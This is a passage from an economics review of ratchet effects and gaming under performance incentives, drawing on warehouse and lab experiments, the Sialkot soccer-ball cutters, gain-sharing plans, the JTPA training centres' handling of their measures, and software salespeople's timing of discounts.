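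One version of the contract imitated the warehouse's. The target was 300 clicks in the first period and, in the second, the average of the worker's first-period clicks and a random number close to 300. The simple version kept the target at 300 throughout but subtracted first-period earnings from second-period earnings. A worker who noticed the subtraction could see that first-period effort added nothing to total earnings.

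People on the complex contract clicked about as much as a comparison group with fixed targets. In the periods when they should have held back, they averaged 440 clicks, while the model predicted at most 397. People on the simple contract averaged 337, close to the predicted 347. A group on zero pay still made about 350 clicks, so people evidently click for reasons other than money. When asked for the best strategy, 44% of those on the simple contract mentioned a reason to go slower at first, compared with 19% on the complex one, where a typical answer was to click fast.

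The simple contract takes back all of the early earnings and the complex one only part, so workers could be expected to react more to the simple one. Comparing clicks with each contract's own optimum is therefore more informative than comparing the raw numbers. A further experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, shows this more clearly. Under the model, a fully informed worker would make no clicks in the early periods of the complex contract and 205 in those of the simple one. Workers actually averaged 425 clicks on the complex contract and 210 on the simple one.

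Abeler and colleagues also ran intermediate versions to find out which features hide the ratchet. Each row below adds one complication to the row above.

| Contract | Share of the predicted slowdown that workers made | Workers who mentioned the reason to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 98% | 80% |
| Random element in the later target | 85% | 71% |
| Early speed lowers the pay for each later click, and not the total | 26% | 58% |
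| Rule stated in target rates instead of money (the complex contract) | 13% | 40% |

The biggest drop comes in the third row. A worker can plan each period separately if the firm subtracts early earnings from later ones, but she has to plan both together if her early speed changes what a later click is worth. Many schemes that reset targets from past speed link the periods in this second way, so their ratchets may be hard to see even if nobody meant to hide them.

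A small gap in workers' understanding of a ratchet can remove most of their reaction to it. By one of the study's estimates, the Mechanical Turk workers on the complex contract behaved as if they saw about 85% of the effect on their later pay, yet they slowed down by only 13% of the predicted amount. A workforce that seems indifferent to a ratchet could therefore change its behaviour quickly once somebody explains it well.

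Some of the warehouse staff had already understood the incentive to hold back. Among the 154 people who took part in both the ten-month trial and the relevant online sessions, those who held back online had also slowed down in the warehouse, by about 6% more than the others. Self-interest would not justify slowing down that much when an average sets the target, so perhaps they did not work through the free-riding argument either. People who scored well on a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers were also better at spotting the ratchet. Length of service made no significant difference, and most participants still missed the incentive after months of experience with it.

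These figures come from the 2023 working paper by Abeler and colleagues. The version they published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 has the same main conclusions.

### Groups, talk and rival employers

Laboratory experiments can isolate two other conditions that differ between the planters and the warehouse workers. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew recruited participants at Texas Tech University for a work task with two paid periods. Some participants had a fixed piece rate throughout, which showed how much people could do when they had no reason to hold back. Others knew their second-period rate would fall if they produced too much in the first. A third set knew the rate would fall if their group as a whole produced too much.

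People held back a lot of output when the cut depended on their own output. They held back very little when it depended on the group's, because each hoped that the others would hold back instead. But groups did restrict their output when members could talk to each other before starting work. Those who restricted their output were also less productive later, probably because they had practiced less. So an employer can lose some of the workers' future skill as well as the output they hold back.

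The result for silent groups fits the ten-month warehouse trial, but the planters withheld a great deal even though the manager looked only at the crew's average. At 20 cents a tree, a planter on the long block who kept to the old pace while the others held back would have made about $115 a day more than they did. The planters apparently passed up this money, which suggests that they talked. At the firm in British Columbia that Amouzou Agbe and Shearer studied, planters ride to the site together in trucks, and crews like that have time to agree on a pace. Bellemare and Shearer found extra withholding on the second trial day on each block, which could mean that the planters had talked overnight, but the pattern disappears when they combine the two blocks.

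In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, workers of high or low ability chose a high or low output in each of two periods, and the firm chose a high or low fee to charge them, much as a taxi owner might set the rent for a cab after seeing what the driver takes in. Many high-ability workers chose low output at first to avoid the high fee. Competition nearly eliminated this withholding, both when firms competed for workers and when workers competed for places. A high-ability worker can leave for another firm if firms are competing. A plausible reason for the result when workers compete is that they expect little surplus later whatever they reveal, so they have little to gain by hiding their ability.

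The idea goes back to Macleod and Kenemoto, who showed in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers* that competition for experienced workers allows efficient piece rates when workers have private knowledge of their own ability. Gibbons's result concerns private knowledge of the job itself. The planters knew how easy the land was, and no rival employer would pay them for knowing it. Rotating workers between jobs may help in such cases, because someone who will soon move on gains little from a better rate.

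Workers in a ratchet experiment also need to believe that the threat of a higher quota is real. Cardella and Depew describe a 1998 laboratory study by Ananish Chaudhuri that found little withholding of output. Participants playing principals seldom raised the quota after high output, so the agents had no reason to hide what they could do. When David Cooper and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1999 with Chinese students and factory managers, the more productive firms did hold back output.

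### Why the planters reacted and the warehouse workers did not

The largest difference is probably how easily the two groups could see the incentive to slow down. The manager told the planters that low output would bring a higher rate. The warehouse workers also had a description of the rule, but they had to work out for themselves that it rewarded going slower. New hires could have learned this from experienced colleagues, but most of the staff who took part in the online experiment had missed it as well.

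The planters also had much more to gain. They won a 25% increase in pay per tree, although they could not have known the amount in advance. The smallest estimate of what the warehouse workers in the first trial lost by ignoring the ratchet is about 6% of the average weekly bonus, or 0.6% of weekly salary. The true loss may have been much larger, but a loss that small would have given them little reason to think about the ratchet.

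Length of stay seems to matter less than the theory implies, at least in the warehouse, where people who stayed long enough to work under the new target reacted no more than chance could explain. The tree-planting experiment does not separate the effect of time from that of crew size.

Complexity alone does not easily explain how the salespeople at CCU behaved. Their targets came from a four-part formula that is harder to follow than the warehouse rule, yet they seem to have held back far more than the warehouse workers. About half of their pay depended on sales relative to the target, and their union objected to how the company set targets. With that much pay at stake, somebody has a reason to work out the rule and explain it to the others.

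The most direct test would give warehouse workers the simple contract in their actual jobs. The company would not allow this because it feared a large and damaging ratchet effect.

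## Soccer-ball cutters who had no share in the savings

Roy's machinists hid shortcuts they had found themselves, whereas piece-rate workers in Sialkot, Pakistan, discouraged their employers from using a better tool that outsiders had supplied. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe how they invented the tool, gave it to randomly chosen firms, and tried to find out why so few used it.

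### A better die that few firms used

In Sialkot, 135 firms produced about 30 million soccer balls a year. The standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. A cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, brings down a hydraulic press, and moves the die along for the next cut. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24% of the sheet.

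The researchers paid a local consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he found none. Then one of the researchers noticed a different cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect designed a die that offsets the pentagons and gets about 272 from a sheet instead of 250. They later learned that mathematicians already knew the pattern and that it appeared in Wikipedia's article on pentagons.

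For the median firm, the die cut the material cost of each pentagon by 6.76%. That is about 1% of the total cost of a ball, because pentagons use only a third of the material. Profit margins in the industry are around 8%. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and firms paid for all the extra time, the saving would be worth about a tenth of a typical firm's profits. It would cover the cost of switching, including the price of the die, in 43 days.

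In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms and showed each firm's own cutter how to use it. Every cutter got 272 pentagons from a sheet within three attempts. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had made more than 1,000 balls with the new die. After 15 months, only 5 of the 35 had met that threshold. One of the 79 firms that received nothing had also adopted the die and ordered 32 of them.

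When 18 of the non-adopters ranked their reasons, ten put the cutters' unwillingness first. Four named problems with printing the panels. A new design for a printing screen costs only about $6, so Atkin and colleagues suspect that the printers were resisting too. The firm that ordered 32 dies paid its workers a monthly salary and a performance bonus, whereas more than 90% of firms paid only by the piece.

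### What the die did to a cutter's pay

A head cutter typically earned about 1.5 rupees (1.5 US cents) per ball, and pentagons took up roughly a third of his cutting time. If the new die doubled that time, each ball would take a third longer and his hourly earnings would fall by a quarter. In later tests, cutters took only 27% longer per sheet with the new die than with the old one, which would lower hourly earnings by 8% at most. But cutters did not know that when the die arrived, and they would receive none of the savings on leather.

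The owners could easily have afforded to make up the difference. At the median firm, cutters' wages were about 0.45% of costs, and the material saving was about 1%. Such a firm could have doubled its cutters' pay and still kept half of the saving.

### Why an owner listens to a biased cutter

An owner who knows that the die slows her cutter down has good reason to doubt his complaints. Atkin and colleagues built a model to explain why she may follow his advice anyway. In it, a new die can be useless (slower, and saves no material), thrifty (slower, but saves enough material to more than cover the extra time), or fast (quicker, but saves no material). The owner can't tell which it is, but the cutter can because he works with dies all day. She sets the piece rate, he gives his opinion, and then she decides whether to adopt the die.

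On a plain piece rate, the cutter wants only a fast die, so he advises against thrifty dies as well as useless ones. Suppose the owner thinks a new die has a 60% chance of being useless, a 20% chance of being thrifty and a 20% chance of being fast. She would lose $100 by adopting a useless die and gain $100 by adopting either of the others. Without advice, she would keep the old die, because adopting the new one would lose her $20 on average. If the cutter recommends the new die, she knows it is fast and gains $100 by adopting it. If he advises against it, there is still a 25% chance that it is thrifty, but adopting it would lose her $50 on average. Following his advice therefore earns her $20 on average, compared with nothing if she ignores it, even though it leads her to reject every thrifty die.

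Strictly speaking, the cutter in the model does not deceive the owner, because she correctly takes "bad" to mean "useless or thrifty". Some real cutters did deceive owners. One owner told the research team that the new die yielded only 2 to 4 extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter told the team privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra, then repeated the lower figure when the owner came into the room.

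Now suppose the owner promises a higher piece rate if the die turns out to lower her costs. If the extra pay makes up for the slower work, the cutter will recommend a thrifty die as well as a fast one. He still has no reason to recommend a useless die, which would slow him down without raising his pay, so she can trust his recommendation. If the higher rate costs her $30 whenever the die is thrifty, her average gain rises from $20 to $34.

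Like a promise not to cut a rate, this works only if the cutter believes her, because she sees the saving only after he has done the work.

### A month's pay for showing that the die worked

In September 2013 the researchers tested this idea on the 31 firms from the original group that were still making balls. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner. At each of these firms they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. The cutter's target was 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes. The researchers paid a third of the money immediately and the rest after the test, so the workers did not have to rely on a promise from their employer.

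The two bonuses totaled $270, paid once, while the median firm stood to save about $413 a month. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five in the bonus group had adopted it and none in the comparison group had. One comparison firm adopted it in the next six months.

The cutter who had given his owner the low figure passed the test with 279 pentagons, then cut 275 from another sheet while the owner watched. The firm adopted the die. At another firm, the owner left the decision to the cutter, who turned the offer down, saying that the owner would not pay him for the extra panels and that the money was "not worth all the tensions in future". A single payment can cover the weeks of learning, but not a permanent fall in earnings.

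Five adoptions are not many, so the researchers also used a permutation test, which measures how often chance alone would produce such a result. If five of the 26 firms were going to adopt the die with or without a bonus, a random draw would put all five in the bonus group about 2% of the time. The full test covered nearly 26 million possible assignments and accounted for how the researchers had grouped similar firms before the draw. None of these assignments produced a larger effect than the one they found in the first six months. The result a year later is weaker. About 6% of assignments gave a larger effect, or 12% if only adoptions recorded in the formal surveys count. Some weakening is natural, because a good tool should eventually spread without a bonus.

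### Was it the money or the message?

Atkin and colleagues show that the payments were too small to have produced the result simply as a subsidy. Each firm received $320, including $50 for the owner's overheads. The median firm would save about $149 a month for each cutter. An owner who gave the die a 50% chance of working and discounted the future at 25% a year would still value those savings at about $4,000. Such an owner would have refused a free die only if switching involved more than $4,000 of expense and trouble, and $320 would change the decision only if the total was between $4,000 and $4,320. Few firms are likely to fall in so narrow a range. In the researchers' simulations, a subsidy alone raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points under most assumptions about owners' beliefs, compared with an actual rise of 32 points. The subsidy explanation comes close only if owners gave the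 die a 1% chance of working, which is hard to believe after they had been offered a demonstration in their own factory.

A reminder wasn't enough either, because the comparison firms got one too. The money may have convinced owners that the researchers believed in the die. The researchers think this is unlikely after so many earlier visits, but they admit they can't rule it out.

Owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation of why their cutters might object, and this alone could have led them to take the objections less seriously. A third group that received the explanation but no money would have shown whether it did.

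An earlier change in the same trade supports the incentive explanation. In 1994, firms began replacing a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two. The new die saved time but no material, so workers on piece rates gained from it immediately. All 14 owners who remembered the timing said they adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

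### Why owners left the pay scheme alone

A small raise might have solved the problem, but the owners did not offer one. When asked why, six of 18 owners said workers would expect more such payments in future. Others thought workers would see the payments as unfair, or had never considered the idea. Cutters mostly felt it was not their place to make suggestions about pay.

Piece rates in Sialkot also change slowly. Ten of 24 firms kept the head cutter's rate the same for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4%. Most rates were round numbers such as 1, 1.5 or 2 rupees a ball, and going from 1.5 to 2 is a one-third raise, far more than was needed to offset the slower die.

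Judging by the model, keeping the old scheme could have been sensible. In the example, conditional pay is worth an extra $14 to the owner when the chance of a thrifty die is 20%. If that chance is 2%, it is worth only $1.40, and modest trouble with the workforce outweighs it. New tools that slow workers down but save material may have been too rare for owners to plan for.

Atkin and colleagues also suggest that rigid rates may protect against the ratchet effect. But a custom of never changing the rate also makes it harder for an owner to raise it for a slower method. If an owner starts adjusting rates for new tools, cutters may expect a lower rate the next time a tool makes them faster.

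### Sharing gains by formula

A gain-sharing plan is meant to set in advance how savings will be divided. One of the best known is the Scanlon plan, named after Joseph Scanlon, an American steelworker and union official who began developing it in the 1930s. It combines committees that collect workers' suggestions with a plant-wide bonus based on labour cost as a share of the sales value of the plant's output.

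Suppose labour has usually cost 20% of the value of production. This becomes the base ratio. In a month when the plant produces $1,000,000 worth of goods, the formula allows a payroll of $200,000. If the actual payroll is $170,000, the $30,000 difference goes into a pool. With a common split of 75% for the workers and 25% for the company, the workers receive $22,500, or about 13% on top of their wages. (Many plans also hold back part of the pool to cover bad months.)

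Management may then decide that 20% is out of date and reset the ratio. The table shows what happens if the workers go on exactly as before.

| Base ratio | Payroll allowed | Actual payroll | Pool | Workers' bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | $200,000 | $170,000 | $30,000 | $22,500 |
| 18.5% (reset halfway) | $185,000 | $170,000 | $15,000 | $11,250 |
| 17% (reset to recent results) | $170,000 | $170,000 | none | none |

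After the full reset, which is rebasing applied to a whole plant, the workers would have to produce nearly 18% more with the same payroll to get their old bonus back.

A company can have honest reasons to reset the ratio. If payroll fell because the company bought a machine, keeping the old ratio would pay workers a bonus for the company's investment. Keeping the ratio can also be unfair to workers. If the company cuts its prices by 5%, the same goods are worth $950,000, the allowed payroll drops to $190,000, and the pool shrinks by a third even though nobody is working less.

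Which costs the formula includes matters as much as the ratio. A standard Scanlon plan would have given the Sialkot cutters another reason to oppose the die. If they were paid by the hour, slower cutting would have raised the payroll, and the formula would have left out the saved leather. A formula based on value added (sales minus the cost of materials) would have included it.

### A car-parts bonus with changing terms

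Helper and Kleiner (2009), in *International Differences in Lean Production, Productivity, and Employee Attitudes*, use financial records, surveys and repeated visits to follow a maker of car sensors and switches they call SP. The company, which paid low wages and had no union, introduced what it called value-added gain-sharing at different times in its American and British plants. Everyone in a plant except a few top managers received the same percentage of pay as a bonus, which ranged from nothing to 15%.

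After adjusting for differences between plants, earlier results and some other factors, Helper and Kleiner found that sales per employee were 18% higher after the plan began, gross profits per employee 17% higher, and value added per employee 10% higher. These figures are weaker evidence for gain-sharing than they look, because SP was also introducing automated work cells, more frequent new products and new quality programmes. The data are also limited. The Massachusetts plants switched fully in 1996, but the other plants' records begin only in 1999, so we cannot compare the two groups at the time of the change. The Ohio data end three months after the plan started there.

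At the older Massachusetts plant, the bonus replaced individual piece rates. Management worried about locking in wages that were too high, so it set the new terms cautiously, though it had not intended a general pay cut. The fastest workers lost $4 to $5 an hour over several years, or 40 to 50% of their pay. Of the surveyed workers who had been on piece rates, 45% felt their pay had fallen and 27% said they now earned more.

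According to an earlier working paper with the same title (Helper and Kleiner 2007), the pool at first depended on how far productivity exceeded its 1991 level, with deductions for defects and bad deliveries. Materials were left out, despite the plan's name, because most workers had no control over them. In 1995 the chief executive said that if the bonus ever went above 15%, it would be time to cut prices to customers instead of paying workers more. A worker who took this seriously had little reason to help push the bonus past that point. In 1998 the chief executive said that SP would soon have to move the benchmark year, or "raise the bar", because it had promised Ford lower prices in return for a long-term contract.

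SP did have reason to worry about a fixed formula. It had underestimated how much one piece of automation would raise recorded productivity, and the chief executive said the mistake "almost killed the plan". In 1998 SP added the costs of materials and capital to the formula, so that it would not owe a large bonus in a year without profits. This gave workers a stake in saving materials, but also made their bonus depend on material prices and on investments they had not chosen. A manager said that only three people in the company could follow the calculation, although most workers understood that defects and late deliveries would cost them money. Lincoln Electric had a similar problem when high productivity coincided with higher material prices and losses on acquisitions. Helper and Kleiner report that Lincoln borrowed money to pay the bonus.

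### Hiding information and withdrawing help

The cutters in Sialkot come close to the ratchet cases. They withheld some of what they knew to protect their piece-rate earnings, although the threat was a slower tool rather than a lower rate or a harder target. The experiment is good evidence that giving workers a reason to support the die increased adoption. The evidence that cutters gave false figures is weaker, since it comes from a few factory visits and owners' recollections. Nobody had promised the cutters a share of the savings, so the experiment can't show how people behave after an employer breaks such a promise.

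SP comes nearer to that question, though its bonuses went unpaid mostly because of the formula, not because it refused to pay what it owed. At the suburban Massachusetts plant, the bonus fell from almost 7% to zero, mainly because of quality problems, and job applications there dropped sharply. Helper and Kleiner could not tell whether the quality problems in the plants that had always paid by the hour came from outside causes or from workers holding back effort because the pay was low. They report no falsified records and no agreed ceiling on output. Their evidence suggests that disappointing bonuses discourage people from joining and perhaps from taking care, but it does not show that the bonuses led anyone to game the measure.

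Each person also has little to gain by gaming a plant-wide bonus. If 500 workers share three quarters of the pool equally, someone whose idea saves $10,000 receives $15 of it, so offering or hiding the idea barely changes that person's pay. Such a plan therefore relies heavily on goodwill. In 1995, when a customer's truck was due in 90 minutes, many people at SP volunteered to sort through 80,000 parts on their own time and find the 5% that were defective.

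## Job-training centres whose measures were rewritten after gaming

A group bonus gives each member little reason to game it, but the group's managers may still game it for the group. This happened in the job-training programme that the US Congress created with the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. More than 620 local centres trained poor people and others who had serious difficulty finding work, and a centre could earn extra money if enough of its trainees got jobs. The Department of Labor revised the measures several times over the next two decades, so the programme has an unusually long record of what happens when a payer keeps correcting its measures.

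### Who paid whom, and for what

Congress wanted the centres to raise their trainees' earning power. Measuring that directly requires comparing trainees with similar people who got no training. The department commissioned such a comparison, the National JTPA Study, in the late 1980s. It covered only 16 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that, for routine use, the department settled for results that centres could count as soon as training ended.

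A trainee counted towards a centre's measures when the centre closed her file. In the early years, the main measures for adults were the share of that year's leavers who had a job on the day the centre closed their files, the average wage of those with jobs, and the cost per job (the centre's spending divided by the number of leavers with jobs).

The federal government supplied the money and defined these measures. The states wrote the rules for the awards and had to set aside about 7% of their training budgets to fund them. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that the average award in 1987 was about $120,000, or 7% of a centre's budget, and that the largest was 57%. Centres could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, but in a survey of 30 centres only three said they did. Managers also wanted the awards because a bigger budget let them train more people, a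 good score helped their professional reputation, and mayors liked to boast about awards to their local centres.

To qualify, a centre had to reach a target, which the programme called a standard. For the employment rate, the department started from the level that three quarters of centres had exceeded over the previous two years, and then adjusted it for local conditions. In Courty and Marschke's worked example, the starting figure of 62.4% drops to 56.6% for a centre with high local unemployment and many trainees on welfare. (The adjustments they list add up to 3.8 points instead of 5.8, so the example probably leaves some out.)

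Georgia paid the whole award for reaching the standards and nothing extra for exceeding them. Under a rule like this, a handful of trainees at the end of the year could decide whether a centre got the whole award or none of it. Illinois paid more for better results until a centre was 40% above the standard, and New Jersey ranked its centres against each other.

### Choosing the day to close a file

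In the programme before JTPA, centres could close a trainee's file whenever they liked. An unemployed trainee lowered a centre's employment rate only once her file was closed, and the department found that some centres kept files open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. Under JTPA, it therefore told centres to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days. This gave trainees some time to find work without letting centres hide failures indefinitely.

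Centres could still raise their recorded success rate by choosing when to close each trainee's file within the ninety days. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl finish a course on the same day. Ana already has a job, Ben finds one five weeks later, and Carl doesn't find one. A centre that closes all three files immediately records one success out of three. If it instead closes Ben's file on his first day at work and Carl's on the ninetieth day, it records two out of three. Ana still counts as a success if she loses her job a week after her file is closed.

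The centre could also choose when to close the files of people like Carl. Suppose the standard is 64% and the centre has closed 180 files by the end of June, when the programme year ends. Ten more people have recently finished training and are still unemployed. The centre can close their files now or carry some of them into the next year.

| Leavers with jobs, out of 180 | Rate so far | Rate if it closes all ten files | Best choice for the centre |
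|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 72.2% | 68.4% | Close all ten, because it passes anyway |
| 120 | 66.7% | 63.2% | Close seven, pass with 64.2%, and carry three over |
| 110 | 61.1% | 57.9% | Close all ten, because it fails anyway and can start the new year clean |

In the middle case, the centre wins its award by moving three files from June to July.

### Did the centres really do this?

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, looked for these patterns in the records of the National JTPA Study, which followed about 20,000 people. They summarise the results in a chapter of Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), *The Performance of Performance Standards*. The centres recorded an employment rate of 58.3%, but it would have been 47.0% if they had closed every file on the last day of training.

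Some of this difference of 11.3 percentage points is legitimate, because people often need a few weeks to find a job, and the department had allowed for that. But the count included jobs people found during the 90 days and left out jobs they lost after the centre closed their file. About a quarter of those who were working when the centre closed their file had left that job three months later.

At the end of the year, centres far above or far below the standard closed the files of unemployed trainees sooner, while centres near it kept them open longer, as in the table. This pattern is harder to explain innocently, because a trainee's need for more time does not depend on how near the centre is to its award. Centres seem to have managed the wage measure in a similar way. When a trainee changed jobs within the 90 days, the centre was more likely to have closed the file during the first job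 if the second one paid less.

Courty and Marschke found three signs that timing went together with worse training. Trainees' earnings gains were smaller at centres that timed more. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less than others. The likely reason is that staff spent time watching files that they would otherwise have spent on trainees. If timing had affected only paperwork, the department could have corrected for it by marking every centre down by the usual amount.

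The comparison between centres is the weakest of the three because it involves at most 16 centres, and because a badly run centre might both train people poorly and spend its time gaming the measures. The second problem affects the June results less, since they compare different times of year, though people who train in June may differ from those who train in March.

Timing also affected centres that recorded their results honestly. The department calculated each new standard from past recorded results, which included gains from timing. A centre that closed each file on the last day of training therefore had to meet standards based on inflated figures.

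### Each revision brought a new response

Courty and Marschke describe the programme's history as a cycle in which the department sets a measure, centres learn how to influence it, the department finds out and changes the measure, and centres start learning again. The 90-day rule was one example of this cycle.

The next big revision replaced measures taken on the day a file closed with ones taken over the following three months. *Making Government Accountable* dates this change to 1990. Courty and Marschke's later chapter describes a slower transition, in which the department first offered the new measures to states in 1988 and made them compulsory after 1992. Federal auditors had reported that centres preferred placing people quickly in any available job to giving them training with lasting benefits, and this concern, more than the timing of files, led to the change.

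The new measures recorded whether a person had a job 13 weeks after the centre closed their file, how many of those weeks they had worked, and how much they earned. A centre could still choose the closing date, but it no longer knew whether the person would be working when employment was measured.

In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres from the National JTPA Study by telephone. Eleven answered the question about what they did during the 13 weeks, and nine said their staff now kept track of people until the period ended. One centre phoned clients in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check that they were "ready for follow-up survey". Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or pressed employers to keep people on. They all stopped after the third month.

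Some of this help was probably useful. The department wanted centres to stay in touch with trainees, and a person who gets through her first three months may well keep the job. But a centre mainly interested in her long-term prospects would have little reason to stop helping her in week 13. The survey relied on managers' memories and did not measure how much money the centres diverted from training, so it can show that they changed their behaviour but not whether trainees were worse off as a result.

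The department dropped the cost measure in the same round of reforms. With a fixed budget, a centre could lower its cost per job only by getting more people into jobs, which favoured short, cheap services. For example, a centre with $600,000 could train 100 people at $6,000 each. If 60% found work, each job would cost $10,000. If it instead gave 200 people a $3,000 job-hunting course with the same success rate, each job would cost $5,000. In January 1990 officials wrote that cost standards had "the unintended effect of constraining the provision of longer-term training programs".

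Removing the cost measure also had an unintended effect. In a 2002 working paper that Heckman and colleagues summarise, Marschke found that centres began to offer more vocational classroom training, which was the longest and most expensive kind but produced the smallest earnings gains of the main kinds on offer. The new follow-up measures seemed to push centres towards training that raised long-term earnings, but removing the cost measure offset this. The cost measure had also given centres a reason to serve many people. Without it, a centre could improve its average by spending more on a few promising people.

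The department may still have been right to drop the cost measure, which may also have led centres to water down their courses. But the decision was not based only on learning from mistakes. Courty and Marschke say they found no evidence that politics or lobbying explains the revisions, but they mention in a footnote that the companies selling classroom training had lobbied to end the cost measure.

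In 2000 the Workforce Investment Act replaced JTPA. It extended the follow-up period to six months, added satisfaction surveys of trainees and employers, and introduced a comparison of each person's earnings before and after training. This comparison addressed an old complaint about cream skimming, the practice of choosing applicants who will look successful on the measure instead of those whom training will help most. Under the earlier measures, a centre could take credit for someone who already had a job when she enrolled and still had it when she left.

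A before-and-after measure can also credit training with a recovery in earnings that would have happened anyway, because people often enter training just after a bad spell. Someone who normally earns $6,000 in six months, but earned only $2,000 in the six months before the course, shows a gain of $4,000 once her earnings return to normal, even if she learned nothing. A centre could exploit this by looking for people who had recently lost a good job. It is unclear whether centres did so, but in 2002 federal auditors warned that local centres might be choosing whom to help mainly to meet their performance targets.

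According to the chapter on standards in Heckman and colleagues' volume, the pressure to show improvement every year probably gave centres and states a reason to start with lower results, so that they would have room to improve. That would be withholding, in a system that had spent nearly twenty years trying to stop inflated results. The chapter infers this from the incentives and does not measure how common it was.

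The department made these revisions slowly, keeping the measures that depended on the closing date for most of the 1980s. Even under each replacement, centres knew exactly when the count would take place. Courty and Marschke suggest picking the date at random within a long window, much as tax authorities pick returns to audit, so that centres have to care about their results throughout the window.

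### Testing a measure before and after it counts

The department usually discovered gaming one trick at a time. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a test that works without knowing the trick. A high employment rate may be a good sign of useful training before rewards depend on it, but afterwards it may only reflect clever timing. A drop in the correlation between the measure and the goal when the rewards begin therefore suggests that agents are gaming the measure.

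Imagine four centres whose training stays exactly the same. Once the rewards start, the two worst centres inflate their figures.

| Centre | Average gain in yearly earnings | Employment rate before rewards | Employment rate after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 50% | 62% |
| B | $200 | 55% | 61% |
| C | $300 | 60% | 60% |
| D | $400 | 65% | 65% |

The correlation between the employment rate and the gain in earnings drops from 1 to about 0.5. Anyone looking only at employment rates would think A had overtaken C, although C's trainees gain three times as much as A's.

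Courty and Marschke applied the test to the follow-up measures introduced in the late 1980s and found some evidence consistent with the predicted fall. This result fits the telephone survey, in which managers described how they worked on the 13-week figures.

The test misses gaming that inflates every centre's figure equally. If all four centres added ten points, the correlation would stay at 1. The test can also wrongly indicate gaming, because a change in the local economy or in the kind of people who enrol might weaken the correlation. It also requires a separate measurement of the goal. The department had one only because it had paid for an experiment, and if it could afford such measurements everywhere, it would not need the proxy.

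Picking the measure that correlates best with the goal in past data does not show how easy that measure is to fake, because the data come from a time when nobody had a reason to fake it. Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to find out is to try the measure. People choosing benchmarks for AI systems face the same problem.

### Was the employment rate worth protecting?

Even an employment rate that centres haven't gamed may be a poor guide to what training achieves. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) compared the programme's short-run measures with its long-run effects and found that the two were only weakly related. Sometimes better scores went with smaller benefits.

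Good training can lead to more training. A woman who does well on a basic course, for example, may go on to study nursing. She counts as a failure because she has no job three months after the course, though in a few years she will earn far more than before. Someone the centre placed in a warehouse job that lasts four months counts as a success.

The same paper looked at cream skimming, the most common criticism of the scheme, and found that it made little difference to efficiency. The experiment had randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could enter the programme and a control group that could not enter for 18 months. Nobody can observe what the same person would have earned both with and without training, so Heckman and colleagues assumed that training might change how much people earned but not how they ranked by earnings. They could then compare, for example, a woman 60%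 of the way up the earnings ranking in one group with a woman at the same point in the other.

For women, the gain was zero in the lowest fifth, where women in both groups earned nothing. Above that, it was positive and roughly constant until the top tenth, where it rose. A centre therefore gained little or no efficiency by picking a woman from the upper middle of the ranking over one from the lower middle. The pattern for men was similar, apart from a dip above the middle.

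They also compared how much different kinds of applicants gained. Women on welfare seemed to benefit somewhat more than other women, so avoiding them would have been slightly wasteful. Men who already had a job when they applied gained more than other men over 18 months, so favouring them might have improved efficiency slightly. Most other differences were too uncertain to interpret, and the samples were small enough that some large differences could have gone undetected.

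Cream skimming can still do harm. Under the Act, centres were to serve people who could benefit from training and were "most in need" of it. If two applicants would gain equally, choosing the better-off one does not reduce total earnings, but it fails the person Congress was most concerned about. The finding also assumes that both applicants cost the same to train.

The weak link between the measures and long-run benefits is the more serious problem, because none of the department's efforts to stop gaming could fix it. Making the employment rate harder to fake gives an accurate count of people with jobs, but the department wanted to know how much training had helped them. Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed research on such schemes in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and found that, on most of the evidence, the schemes failed to push centres towards greater benefits for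 trainees but did encourage cream skimming and strategic behaviour.

### When the principal leaves the rule alone

The training centres faced rules that kept changing, whereas Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied salespeople under a known, fixed rule. They worked for a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems that companies use to run their business, and earned an accelerating commission, a percentage that rose as they sold more within a quarter.

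Suppose the commission is 5% on the first $1 million in a quarter and 15% on everything above that. A salesperson has just reached $1 million, and a customer is planning to buy a $500,000 system next quarter. If she waits, she will earn 5% of $500,000, or $25,000. If she offers a 20% discount to get the customer to sign now, she will earn 15% of $400,000, or $60,000. Her employer would lose $100,000 in revenue and pay her $35,000 more.

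Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal. He estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. His checks suggest that the pattern is not explained by the company deliberately offering discounts to customers who are reluctant to pay the full price.

A promise to keep the terms fixed can therefore remove the fear of a higher target and still leave a good deal of gaming. The salespeople had no need to hide what they could sell, but they knew exactly where the higher rates began and could plan around them. Their gaming changed the prices customers paid, while the training centres mostly changed dates on records.

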